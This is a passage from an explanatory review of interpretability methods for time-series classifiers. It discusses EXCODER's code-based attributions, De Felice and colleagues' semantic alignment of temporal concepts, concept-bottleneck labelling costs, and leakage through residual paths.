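*EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an autoencoder to represent each stretch of 25 time steps by one code from a small learned list. A classifier then takes these codes as input. If the stretches didn't overlap, an ECG with 5,000 time points would become 200 codes, so an attribution map would contain 200 scores.

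The codes also make it easier to choose a replacement for a removed part of the input. During training, Hahn and colleagues replace 10 or 15 per cent of the codes with a special "unknown" code, so the classifier has already been trained on such inputs when an attribution method later removes a code in the same way. They report that explanations became much more compact while the classifier maintained its performance.

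Their new measure of explanation quality tests whether the highlighted stretches resemble training stretches with the same label. A stretch typical of faulty engines can therefore score well even if the classifier ignores it. Each code also still needs a name. An engineer can plot the stretches that share a code, but she must then interpret them, just as she would have to interpret the features of a sparse autoencoder to label them.

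### Keeping a concept right over time

De Felice and colleagues want both the quantities and the steps between them to match those an expert uses, which they call semantic alignment. They distinguish instantaneous concepts, such as overheating, from dynamic ones, such as thermal stress, whose future values the user wants to predict. If $U_t$ and $Z_t$ are the network's variables, and $C^U_t$ and $C^Z_t$ the matching concepts, alignment requires

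$$P(U_t = C^U_t \mid x_{\le t}) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(Z_{t+1} = C^Z_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = 1$$

at every step. The second condition has no counterpart for still images.

Suppose the network correctly estimates the thermal stress at 10 units at noon. While the machine runs hot, the stress grows by 2 units an hour, but the network has learned to add 2.2. An hour later its estimate is 12.2 instead of 12, an error nobody would notice. By noon the next day it is 62.8 instead of 58. If the machine needs to stop at 60, the network wrongly predicts a failure, and its explanation, "thermal stress above 60", is easy to read but false.

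Checking the concept against labels at the current step would not reveal this, because the estimate at noon was correct. De Felice and colleagues therefore propose a training loss with separate weighted terms for wrong answers, wrong concepts at the current step, and wrong concepts at later steps. In the example, the third term would push the 2.2 towards 2.

They also require each mechanism, the rule that links one concept to another or to its own future, to belong to a set the user considers admissible. For example, an engineer might require that more stress never reduces degradation. Such constraints make a model easier to reason about, but they don't replace the third term. A constraint that stress never falls while the machine is hot allows an increase of 2.2 as well as an increase of 2.

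No trained network is likely to satisfy the definition as written, since a single wrong value violates it. The definition also assumes that the recorded series determines each concept, but wear on a bearing, for example, also depends on lubrication, which a temperature trace may not reveal. De Felice and colleagues presented the work as a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It contains a definition and a blueprint but no experiment, so whether the three-part loss prevents drift in practice is untested.

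### Build the explanation in, or add it afterwards

De Felice and colleagues argue for building interpretability into the network because an explanation added afterwards is a different model from the one that made the prediction, so nothing guarantees that it is faithful to that model. They support this with the weight-scrambling tests and the impossibility theorem. But the theorem covers only complete and linear attributions, so it doesn't rule out direct tests of a trained network, such as narrowing a QRS complex and running the network again.

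Networks with built-in concepts can still have this problem. STELLE's last stage is a neural network, and Ferfoglia and colleagues use integrated gradients to score how much each formula contributed to its prediction. The theorem covers integrated gradients, so changing a formula with a high score might not change the prediction. The bottleneck for the machine avoids this only because its last layer is linear.

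The most practical objection is the amount of labelling required. Pandey and colleagues write that concept bottlenecks typically need dense annotations, which are often impractical in high-stakes applications. Labelling three concepts at each of 50 steps in 60,000 machine series would take nine million values. If a program computes one of the concepts, overheating, from a threshold, six million remain, and labelling only every tenth step reduces that to 600,000. De Felice and colleagues suggest such sparse labelling, as well as automatic labels from language models or from tools that search trained networks for concepts. They point to Steerling-8B, a language model built around concepts, which reportedly matches models trained on 2 to 16 times more data. That result is encouraging for text, but a language model's label for a waveform needs the same checks as its label for a hidden feature,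 because a bottleneck trained on wrong labels will learn concepts that don't match their names.

Leakage occurs when information affects the output without being part of what the concepts are meant to represent. If the chosen concepts leave out something useful, accuracy falls, so designers often add a residual path that carries other information straight to the output. Suppose such a path adds 3 to the machine's logit. When the engineer corrects the stress from 6 to 2, the logit falls from 5 to 1, but the failure probability is still 73 per cent because her correction doesn't change what the residual path adds. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that leakage limits such interventions and call controlling it in time-series models an open problem. Information can also leak through the concepts themselves. Thermal stress is a real number, so a network could in principle use its third decimal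 place to record which machine the series came from.

The hardest objection to answer is that a strict bottleneck will discard patterns nobody has named, such as a sign of heart disease that cardiology has no word for. The Kats result suggests that leaving out one quantity can lower accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. De Felice and colleagues reply that the trade-off is overstated, that residual paths and unsupervised concepts can recover the lost accuracy, and that some of the advantage of deep networks may come from overfitting to benchmarks. The weak results of the deep networks on small datasets are consistent with their view. But the accuracy recovered by the residual path comes from unnamed evidence, so it can't be credited to the interpretable part. A designer could report accuracy both with and without the path.

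How much a bottleneck limits a network therefore depends on how complete the experts' vocabulary is. For a machine that fails from heat, three concepts might be enough, and the engineer gets a model she can correct. For a new sensor, or a disease whose signs are poorly understood, a strict bottleneck would mostly reproduce what people already know. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of trained networks could help in such cases by revealing patterns that experts might turn into concepts. An expert would still have to test whether the network uses such a pattern before basing a new model on it.
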